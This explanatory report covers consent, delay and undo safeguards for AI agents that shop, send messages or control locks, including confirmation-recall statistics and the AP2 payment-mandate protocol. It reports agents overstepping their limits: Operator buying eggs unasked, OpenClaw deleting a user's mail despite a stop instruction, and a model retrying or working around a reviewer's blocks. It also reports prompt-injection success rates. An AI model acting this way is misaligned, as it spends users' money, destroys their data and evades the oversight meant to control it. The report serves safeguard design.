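# Per-action consent and time-delayed confirmation for AI actions with physical or financial consequences

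## What is per-action consent, and how does it differ from a delay or an undo window?

Per-action consent is a person's approval of one specified action, shortly before an AI agent carries it out. For example, a shopping assistant might fill a grocery basket and then wait for its user to press "Buy". Time-delayed confirmation is a looser set of safeguards that put time between a request and its final effect. The assistant may wait before acting, announce the action and leave a few seconds for someone to stop it, or act at once and allow a period for reversal. A single product can use all of these, and a user who confuses them may think an action is waiting for approval when it is already under way.

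Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. It acts through tools, which are other software it can use, such as a shop's checkout or the control interface of a smart lock. They treat autonomy, or how much an agent runs without its user's involvement, as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

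A mistake in a conversation usually stays on the screen, where the user can ignore it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same mistake in live software can delete a file or cause an unintended transfer. They add that even a small step can have serious consequences, since a single click can confirm something destructive. Payments and physical effects are harder still to contain because other people act on them. For example, a shop might ship the goods, or somebody might walk through the open door.

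Developers have mostly responded by keeping a person involved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval of individual actions as they came up, 14 let users write rules in advance, and 16 let users limit the agent's reach, such as to certain folders. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Several of the best-known systems are coding agents, so the counts are only indirect evidence about agents that shop or control door locks.

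### The safeguards and the silence test

Per-action consent works through an approval request, which is a message, screen or spoken question that asks a person to allow or refuse an action. A standing rule is one the person sets in advance for a whole kind of action, with the value allow, ask or never. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which the software applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends any remaining actions to a human. Standing rules therefore determine whether an approval request appears.

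The remaining safeguards rely on timing. A hold is a period in which the system has recorded a requested action but does not carry it out. A countdown is a short, announced delay after which the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. An undo window is a set period after the agent carries out or orders an action, during which someone can reverse it with little or no loss.

The quickest way to tell these apart is to suppose that the person says nothing, perhaps because the phone is in another room.

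| Safeguard | If the person says nothing | When the action takes effect | What the person can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action consent | Nothing happens | After the person says yes | After the yes, only what the action itself allows |
| Standing rule | "Allow" lets the action through, "never" blocks it, "ask" produces an approval request | Under "allow", at once | Only what the action itself allows; a new rule affects later actions |
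| Hold | Depends on how the hold ends | When the hold ends in release | Everything, while the hold lasts |
| Countdown | The action goes ahead | When the time runs out | Everything, until the time runs out |
| Undo window | The action stands | Before or as the window opens | Whatever the window covers, until it closes |

If the user doesn't respond, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while an action on a countdown goes ahead and one with an undo window can no longer be undone. Missing an approval request therefore leaves an errand undone, whereas missing a countdown can result in an unwanted purchase. A hold can work like an approval request or a countdown, and users can't tell which from the word "hold" on a screen. If the action lapses unless someone confirms it, the hold is per-action consent with a wait attached; if the system releases the action automatically, it is a long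 countdown.

Sometimes an action should go ahead even if no one responds. Inagaki argues in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that automatic speed brake retraction could have prevented the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded at once to a ground-proximity alert but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. A leak detector that needs approval before it shuts off the water also depends on a person to act, though the stakes are lower. Approval requests also take attention, and people who answer many of them may stop checking them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

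### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

The distinction between approving and vetoing is much older than AI assistants. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wrote their ten-level scale of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant it as guidance for designers.

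Levels 5 to 7 of the scale matter most here. In the simplified wording of 1992, which Inagaki reproduces, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 it acts and then necessarily informs the human. Level 5 is per-action consent and level 6 is a countdown. An undo window fits most naturally at level 7, although the levels describe only who decides and who is informed, not whether anyone can reverse the action.

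*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) goes back to the 1978 table, where the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Later wording gives the human only a restricted time. A five-second countdown satisfies that wording but arguably fails the original. A countdown also needs a working way to stop the action, or it only notifies the human. Johnson and colleagues noticed that level 6 seems to require both a stop function and a human who is paying attention, yet the table lists no stop function.

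They also recovered the table's title, which limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers extended the scale to whole activities. This matters for AI agents because an errand is rarely one step, and consent given at the start may not cover a choice that comes up halfway through.

Aviation distinguishes between management-by-consent, where the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees, and management-by-exception, where it can start an action on its own. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and pilots most often cited control as the reason. Their preferences shifted toward management-by-exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. These are stated preferences from professionals whose job includes watching the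 automation. Someone cooking dinner while an assistant works in the background is less likely to notice an unwanted action in time to stop it.

Recent accounts of AI agents keep parts of this scheme. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, and the two most autonomous are "approver" and "observer". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns, none of them a timed veto: approval before an action, review of the results afterwards, and escalation to a human when the software detects a risk signal.

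### Who is asking, and is this what they want?

Even a prompt approval can fail, because the wrong person may have given it or the approver may have agreed to the wrong thing. A single check rarely catches both problems.

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for developers who connect smart-home devices to Google Assistant, separates checks on identity from checks on intent. One kind of challenge asks for a PIN. The other asks for a yes or no, and can read the setting back first. In Google's example, a user tells the assistant to set the air conditioner to heat without giving a temperature, and the assistant asks whether they want the heat at 28 degrees. This checks intent by letting the user confirm a detail that the request left open. It doesn't establish who is speaking, since anyone in the room can say yes.

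The PIN has the opposite problem, because the prompt doesn't name the action. When the user asks to unlock the door, the assistant replies, "Can I have your security code?" It asks the same question in a second PIN example from Google, for dimming the living room light. If the assistant had misheard the command, the user couldn't tell from the question, and a correct code would trigger the wrong action. Google calls for a PIN to unlock a door but only a yes or no to lock it, which seems sensible because a stranger gains much more from an unlocked door.

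A step-up check is a PIN or fingerprint that the system demands only for riskier actions. It helps against strangers but not against overreach, where an agent working for the right person goes beyond what that person asked. To guard against overreach, the approval request must show the action itself, and the approval must be bound to that action, meaning it is valid only for the exact action shown, such as a payment of this amount to this payee. Without binding, a person's approval could be used for a different action from the one they read and agreed to.

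### How much of an action can anyone take back?

Undo often reverses less than people expect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for judging it by consequences, because reverting a file on one computer does not retract a version that has already gone out, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has copied. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: the system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes by how far each falls short of these conditions.

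| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the recorded earlier state back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an outcome the person accepts | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes access and physical changes | Ask each time |
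| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices; includes disclosure of information | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, the draft put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. A later review by Sufi cast doubt on these labels. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 ratings in the sample matched the draft, while 67 were more pessimistic. Only two tools in the sample were rated fully restorable. A review by one co-author with AI help does not establish the right labels, but it suggests that a confident claim that an action can be undone should be checked.

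Reversing an action can also do damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy wiped out any edits someone else had made in the meantime. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed at all. For these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the interface make this clear to the user and offer the next best option, such as a follow-up message.

### Three requests

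For a $60 grocery order, an approval request that shows the basket, the total and the address works well but adds an interruption. A standing rule that allows groceries up to $75 removes the interruption and matches the approved budget in R2, but it wouldn't catch an order for the wrong groceries. Holding the order until the evening causes little inconvenience if delivery is tomorrow. A ten-second countdown is too short for reading a basket. An undo window is probably the best fit, as long as it closes before the shop packs the order. After that, recovery depends on refunds, and fresh food may not qualify. For a routine order, a spending limit and a few hours to cancel would be enough.

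That combination is useless for unlocking a front door. A standing "allow" lets anyone the assistant can hear open the door. A countdown unlocks it unless someone objects, and nobody is there to object when the house is empty. A hold of several hours protects the house but leaves its owner waiting outside. An undo window also fails, because relocking the door does nothing about anyone who has already come in. Per-action consent helps only if the system knows who is consenting, so the safeguard that matters here is the step-up check, which the grocery order hardly needed.

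With the call to book a table, the problem arises during the call. The user can approve the call before the assistant dials, and a countdown at that point would do little harm. But then the restaurant has no table at 7:30, offers 9:15 and wants a card number for the deposit. The user's approval covered neither the new time nor the deposit. Asking the user again keeps the person at the restaurant waiting on the line, and a delay may lose the table. The assistant can cancel the booking later, if the restaurant allows it, but the restaurant will already have heard the user's name and card number.

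Waghmare and Sufi class an action by its gravest effect, and deliberately giving information to an outsider is R4. A call to reserve a table for dinner would therefore rank above unlocking a front door. They treat severity as a separate question, so this ranking doesn't mean the call is more dangerous. An R4 action can still go ahead with explicit authorization. For the call, the user would have to give that authorization before the assistant dials, as a standing rule such as any table for four between seven and eight with no deposit, and an instruction to hang up politely if the restaurant offers anything else.

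## Which actions does an assistant stop for, and what enforces the stop?

An approval request can't protect anyone if the agent never sends it. An assistant needs a way to identify actions that require a person's approval and a way to block them until the person approves. In many assistants, the AI model does both by following written instructions, and it doesn't do either reliably.

### Perform, ask, supervise or refuse

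OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview. It used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor, so it could press almost any button on almost any site. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on the product, separates the user's goal, such as buying a new pair of shoes, from the steps toward it, such as opening the retailer's checkout page. OpenAI rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

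As a result, Operator handled tasks in four ways. It could search for shoes on its own. It had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On some sites, including email services, it ran only in "watch mode", in which the software paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It refused certain tasks altogether, including stock trades and banking transactions. Watch mode is a form of management-by-exception, since the agent acts without asking as long as someone is there to object. The software can detect whether the user is present, but not whether they are following what the agent does.

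Before adding safeguards, OpenAI also ran the model on 100 prompts of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. A policy of stopping only for spending would have covered the food order but not the medication reminder, which was arguably the most dangerous mistake.

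ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 with much the same scheme. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once a sensitive site triggered it, and the refusals covered gambling, regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts. These refusals depended on the model's training and sometimes failed. In OpenAI's tests, the agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it should have refused, compared with 98% for a version of Operator built on the o3 model.

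OpenAI's newer agents rely on a written confirmation policy, which the company gives the model as instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives purchases and certain communications as examples of actions that need the user's approval first. The same model also powers dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers. Dots have a separate policy because they take on work without waiting for a new request each time.

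Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also add their own confirmation policy to OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. Business administrators can limit which sites and apps the agent uses and set when a person must confirm, as Collab365 reported in *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*. Two assistants that run on the same model may therefore stop for different actions, and a user can't tell which ones from the model's name.

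Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies more on its users to decide which actions need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes standing rules that can cover particular tools, commands, file locations or web domains. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions. A programmer can probably write sensible rules, but someone who wants help with groceries is less likely to know which command spends money.

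### How often do models ask when they should?

OpenAI reports confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the model asks for it. For Operator, the company tested 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. It has published similar results for later models, including in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | General actions | High-stakes messages | Financial transactions |
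|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not separate | not separate |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 99% | 98% |

The tests may have changed between models, so small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI also considers the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate, because many apparent failures were faults in the evaluation. Still, the general rate barely changed in eighteen months. At 93%, a model would miss at least one confirmation in about one in five errands that require three, if the misses are independent. Recall also doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

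OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This seems optimistic, because if the model asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users can miss only about one in fifty of the errors they are shown for the reduction to reach 90%.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports less reassuring results from a harder test. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Adding the confirmation policy to the models' instructions lowered the unauthorized transaction rate from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

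A written policy helps a great deal when the model is otherwise careless, and Astra seems to have learned most of that caution in training. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so 4.3% isn't an estimate for everyday shopping. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on financial confirmations in July but still made unauthorized transactions in September's test with the policy in place, so a high score on the easier test evidently doesn't rule them out.

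### Three ways to trigger a stop

The simplest trigger for a stop is the model's own judgment. OpenAI trained the o3 version of Operator on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse, and the original Operator also had written instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, published a copy that the researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The instructions required a final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, deleting something or sending a message. They did not require confirmation for adding items to a cart.

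This is sensible, and a company can change it quickly. When testers found weaknesses in how dots handled confirmations and sensitive disclosures, OpenAI rewrote the policy, and the problems eased in the scenarios it retested, including ones in which a user had told the dot never to ask permission. But the model has to recognize the last step when it gets there, and on a site with one-click ordering that step may look like any other button.

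The model also has to judge what to do when nobody answers. Astra can ask a question in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. According to the developer site Tenten, if no answer comes, it may fill routine gaps with reasonable assumptions, but it waits on consequential choices. Whether Astra proceeds without an answer therefore depends on how it rates the choice.

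Long-running agents make this harder, because a permission given for one task may not apply to the next. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then a series of related ones, then a final task, often changing what the agent was allowed to do without telling it. The agent exceeded its authorization in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches and describes the violations as moderate, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks. In a separate test in which the environment changed partway through a task, dots passed all 17 cases where the change to their permissions was explicit. They seem to handle permission changes better when told about them than when they have to infer them.

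A fixed list avoids judgment by attaching a rule to each tool. The software looks up the requested action and applies the listed rule. For example, Google requires a PIN before its assistant unlocks a door, and Claude Code's rules work the same way. This approach is predictable and easy to check if each tool does roughly one thing.

Rules based on which tool an agent uses are a poor fit for agents that drive a screen, because their main tool is a click. The same click can open a photograph or confirm a deletion, so a rule about clicking would block nearly everything or nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that commands and direct software calls are often easier to audit, but each one can give the agent more authority over files or networks. For screen-driving agents, a list of sites is a workable substitute. Watch mode partly took this approach, since it applied on certain websites.

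The third approach is a classifier, a model that labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. A user can write "never delete" without knowing which tools delete. Yan built one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The classifier sits in a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the service. When the agent first discovers a tool, the classifier reads its name, description and list of inputs, and stores the labels. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. It applies the strictest matching rule, and asks the user if no rule matches or a label is uncertain.

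To test the labels, Yan chose 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and had three people label each tool. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the classifier's instructions and held back the other 100 for testing. The classifier matched the human labels on the main action for 90% of those 100 tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. Searching for words such as "delete" in the name or description got the main action right for 78% of all 120 tools, so the language model was a moderate improvement.

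Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The 14% miss rate can occur alongside 90% agreement on the main action because that measure doesn't count a missing secondary label as an error. For example, a tool that sends a file and then deletes the original could count as correct with the label "send" alone, but a "never delete" rule would then miss it.

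Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the leak slightly, to 11%, and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The classifier was usually confident when it was wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels across runs.

Another limit is that the classifier labels each tool rather than each call, so a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment made with the same tool get the same label. Yan also didn't test it on tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which would be an obvious way to attack it. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, which seems right given that it let one tool in seven through under ordinary conditions.

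### Stops the model is told to observe and stops the software enforces

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, told Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs "I can have delivered". The search required Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, so Operator had access to accounts that could place orders. It bought a carton without asking, and the eggs were delivered. The charge was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

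OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case wasn't the only one. Few actions call for confirmation more clearly than a purchase, and Operator's written instructions named purchases. The shop's checkout didn't require proof that Fowler had agreed. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized, are meant to supply that proof.

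A year later Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's inbox and calendar. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it began deleting emails after Yue connected the real one. Yue "couldn't stop it from my phone", according to a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

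Dataconomy says the stop failed because the real inbox was large enough to trigger a technical process that removed Yue's instruction. The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the cause is hard to confirm from outside, but an instructed stop could plausibly fail this way. The instruction was only text in the model's input, and if that text was removed, nothing else prevented the agent from acting on the inbox.

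Yue's attempts to intervene had the same weakness, because they were further instructions to a model that was already not following one. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows Yue asking the agent what it is doing while it keeps running commands to delete mail. The deletions ended only when Yue reached the computer and shut down every process the agent was running on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OpenClaw then apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise was no more binding than the original instruction. A countdown that the user can cancel only by sending the agent a chat message could fail in the same way.

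Outsiders can deliberately defeat an instructed stop. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried such attacks on OpenAI's models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is large, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a reasonable chance of success.

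An enforced stop works even if the model has lost its instructions or an attacker has replaced them. In Claude Code the application checks the user's rules, and in Yan's design the proxy does, so a blocked call never reaches the tool. But enforcement doesn't improve the choice of what to block, and Yan's proxy enforces a label even if it is wrong.

Judgment and enforcement can also work together. In Codex, OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. If the reviewer rejects a command, the software blocks it and tells the first model not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested how models respond by starting each run just after a rejection. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

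The reviewer can also miss forbidden actions. OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action the user had permitted became forbidden, then checked whether the reviewer caught it. The reviewer did slightly worse when the user's authorization was ambiguous. Fowler's request for eggs "I can have delivered" shows this kind of ambiguity, since a hasty reader could take it as an instruction to buy them.

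Enforcing every stop would be clumsy, and even when a stop is enforced, the person asked may approve too easily. In Yan's separate user study, people approved many actions that went beyond their requests. It makes more sense to enforce stops for the few actions where failing to stop could do serious harm, such as payments, mass deletions and operating door locks, and leave minor ones to the model's judgment.

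Even then, the stop has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. OpenClaw deleted Yue's mail by running commands in a terminal, so a rule attached to a "delete email" tool might never have applied. A login that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented deletion by any method.

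## How does a person approve a purchase made by an AI agent?

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to give shops the proof of approval that was missing when Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Under AP2, the shop and the companies that handle the card payment check signed records of the buyer's approval, called mandates, before the order goes through.

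Suppose someone asks an assistant for running shoes under $120. What the buyer signs depends on whether they stay to see the final basket.

### Approving the final basket

The assistant finds a pair for $112 with shipping and puts it in a basket. The shop replies with a signed checkout, a digital file that nobody can change without invalidating the shop's signature. A sample file in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the exact product and size, the total, the shipping method and a 30-day return policy. The assistant also gets the buyer's payment options from a credential provider, such as a wallet company, and picks a card.

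The buyer then has to see the order somewhere the assistant can't misdescribe it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, calls this a trusted surface. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model, because a model that had misunderstood the request could also misdescribe the order. A sample confirmation in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, for one adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150, shows the shop's name and a table with the item, quantity, price and total. Our buyer would see the shoes and $112, and confirm with a fingerprint or something similar.

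The trusted surface then signs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and contains the shop's signed checkout. The Payment Mandate covers the money and names the payee, the amount and the card. A hash links them. This is a short code that software calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Both mandates carry the same one:

code in the Checkout Mandate = code in the Payment Mandate = hash(signed checkout)

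If the shop later swaps the shoes or raises the price, the new checkout produces a new code that doesn't match the approval. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the order in which the mandates go to different companies.

| Who | What they receive | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | The Payment Mandate | Checks it, then issues a payment token |
| Card network and card issuer | Possibly the Payment Mandate, plus a signal that an AI agent was involved | Approve the payment, refuse it or ask for another check |
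| Shop | The Checkout Mandate and the token | Compares the approved order with the current basket, then starts the payment |
| Shop's payment processor | The token, with the Payment Mandate inside | Confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout |

The shop doesn't need the card number, and the card issuer doesn't need to know what was bought. Someone could still try to work out what is in the basket by comparing its hash with the hashes of known orders. To prevent this, AP2 requires the shop to use a type of signature that is different each time, even for identical files.

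Afterwards the shop and its payment processor each send back a signed receipt, which refers to the mandate by its own hash.

This is per-action consent with binding. According to the AP2 specification, an ordinary web checkout often serves the same purpose when the buyer is present. AP2 therefore probably matters more when the buyer is absent.

The approval can be signed with the buyer's key or with one held by the company that provides the agent. In the first case, the buyer has a digital credential from an issuer the shop trusts, such as a payment card stored on a phone, and approving the purchase produces a signature from that credential. In the second, the company collects the buyer's approval on its own screen, then signs on the buyer's behalf. This is simpler to set up, but the evidence that the buyer agreed then comes from the company whose agent placed the order, so the shop has to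 trust that company's screen and its handling of the key. AP2 requires the company to keep the key where the agent cannot access it.

In the sample request for the rabbit, the agent assembles the text for the screen and the mandates for signing as separate items. Unless the trusted surface checks that they match, a buyer could read about one purchase and sign for another.

### Signing limits and leaving

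Suppose the shoes cost $140 and the buyer wants to wait for a sale without having to keep checking the price. AP2 gives almost the same example, in which the buyer tells the agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100".

The agent must first restate its interpretation of what to buy. The buyer confirms on the trusted surface and signs open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent couldn't use them. When the price falls, the agent builds the order and uses its own key to sign closed mandates, which cover one specific purchase. It presents both the open and closed mandates. The shop checks the goods against the buyer's limits, and the credential provider checks the payment.

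An open mandate is a standing rule in the sense used earlier, but it is narrow and has an expiry date. The limits below come from AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the checkout documentation.

| Limit | What the buyer can fix | For the running shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Currency, maximum and, optionally, minimum | No more than $119.99 |
| Allowed shops | A list of sellers and payees | Two shops the buyer knows |
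| Line items | Acceptable product codes and quantities | One pair, from three listed models in the right size |
| Payment instruments | A list of cards or accounts | The debit card only |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest payment date | Before the race on the 20th |
| Recurrence and budget | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and the total it may spend | Not needed for a single pair |

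Buyers can also restrict which payment companies may start a transfer. The amount range applies to the whole payment, so $115 shoes with $8 shipping would fail. Buyers on a budget usually want this, but it may surprise someone who was thinking of the label price.

The cap is part of the Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the card payment. A shop that uses an outside payment processor therefore doesn't have to learn that the buyer would have paid up to $120. The agent also shows each company only the limits it needs for its check, so a shop on the buyer's list doesn't have to see which competitors are on it.

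Limits on the goods are less flexible, because they consist of product codes. AP2's example allows a red or a blue pair of shoes plus one pair of socks. An order for the blue shoes and the socks passes, but an order for both pairs of shoes without socks fails, as does an order for shoes alone. The shop has to match each item in the basket to one entry on the buyer's list, with every entry filled and no items left over. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard way to match supplies to demands. If the shop added a shoe-care kit, the basket would fail even if the total stayed under the cap.

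But a product code can't express "comfortable" or "good for wet pavements". The agent has to turn such wishes into a list of models before the buyer leaves, and the buyer has to look at the list. AP2's other example is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for at most $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but the location is much harder because the tickets may not have product codes before they go on sale. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and a company that doesn't recognize one must treat it as unmet. This protects buyers from shops that ignore unfamiliar parts of a mandate, but a new limit works only where shops have adopted it.

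AP2 defines the maximum spend as a whole number of cents, and its full sample for a pair of sneakers correctly writes a $200 cap as 20000. But the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two units could turn a $120 cap into a $12,000 one.

AP2 recommends that a mandate expire after the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and the mandates in the sneaker sample last one hour. But an agent waiting for a sale might need several weeks, during which it can spend the money without asking. Limiting the mandate to a few shops and shoe models makes this much safer, because an attacker who took over the agent could do little more than buy the listed shoes for the buyer.

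### When the buyer has to come back

AP2 distinguishes between an order that breaks a limit and one that nobody can check. If the price of the shoes drops only to $125, it is still over the buyer's limit, so the mandate doesn't cover them and the credential provider should refuse. The agent can keep looking or ask the buyer to sign a mandate with a higher limit.

If the shop or credential provider can't tell whether an order meets a limit, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which can bring the buyer back to approve the final basket directly. The shop may also require the buyer's confirmation when it isn't sure it can meet the request, for instance because the buyer didn't name a specific product.

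The card issuer can also interrupt a purchase. AP2 keeps existing checks such as 3-D Secure, which banks use to ask customers to confirm online card payments. This report calls such a request a step-up check. It must appear on a trusted surface, and only the buyer can complete it, so an agent shopping overnight may have to wait for the buyer.

Companies that can block the payment therefore control most refusals and extra checks. But one important rule relies on the agent to comply, even though the mandates are supposed to limit the agent's behavior. To prevent duplicate orders, AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt. An agent that ignored this rule could try to buy the same shoes at both shops on the list. Credential providers would be wise to keep their own record of which mandates an agent has used, which they need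 to do anyway to enforce a budget.

### Binding and the EU's dynamic linking

European law already requires some approvals to be valid only for one exact payment. This rule, called dynamic linking, has been part of the EU's technical standards for online payments (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) since 2019. When a customer approves a remote payment, the bank or card issuer must tell the customer the amount and the payee, then produce an authentication code that works only for that amount and payee. The standards exempt some payments, including certain small ones.

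The rule is meant to stop an attacker from changing a payment after the customer approves it. Suppose a customer approves €112 to a shoe shop, and malicious software on the phone replaces the shop's account with a criminal's before the order reaches the bank. With an ordinary one-time password, the bank would receive a valid code and might pay. Dynamic linking ties the code to the shoe shop and €112, so the code doesn't authorize the altered payment.

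AP2 also ties approval to the goods. If a shop replaced this year's model with last year's at the same price, the purchase would still satisfy dynamic linking because the amount and payee hadn't changed, but the new checkout wouldn't match the hash under AP2. Neither system prevents the shop from sending the wrong shoes, although the signed checkout would show what the shop had agreed to send.

Open mandates are harder to reconcile with the EU's dynamic linking rule than approval of the final basket. The buyer authenticates before the agent has found the shoes, so there is no final amount to link to, only a maximum. A bank could ask the buyer to authenticate again once the agent finds a pair, but this would remove much of the benefit of leaving the agent to shop alone. Otherwise the payment would presumably have to be exempt from the authentication rules or of a kind they don't cover.

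Binding also doesn't prove that the buyer read the order. According to AP2, once the mandates and receipts pass verification, they can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". At best they show what the trusted surface displayed. Suppose the buyer wanted a women's size 9, but the screen listed a men's size 9 and the buyer approved it while getting on a train. The mandate is valid and every check passes, even though the order is wrong. The signature proves only that somebody with access to the buyer's credential approved the order. A later section on liability covers whether such a record should count against the buyer in a dispute.

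The checks also don't cover how the agent chose. A prompt injection on a product page might lead it to pick a poor pair at $119 over a better one at $90. If both models were on the buyer's list, the order would comply with every limit. Tight limits only reduce how much such an attack can cost.

These checks work only if companies implement them properly. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body with a working group on these protocols, cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process and worked regardless of which AI model was shopping.

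### Tokens, shop connections and ChatGPT's checkout

A mandate proves that the buyer approved a payment, but the agent still needs a way to pay. Giving it the card number would be risky, because anyone who got hold of a leaked number could use it to buy anything. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe have each developed a limited credential, often called an agent token, that an agent can use instead. Each works only with its own company's network, and AAIF points out that nobody has published an open standard that covers all of them.

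Agent tokens and mandates solve different problems. A token restricted to one shop and $120 would limit the damage from a mistake, much like a prepaid card, but by itself it wouldn't show what the buyer had asked for.

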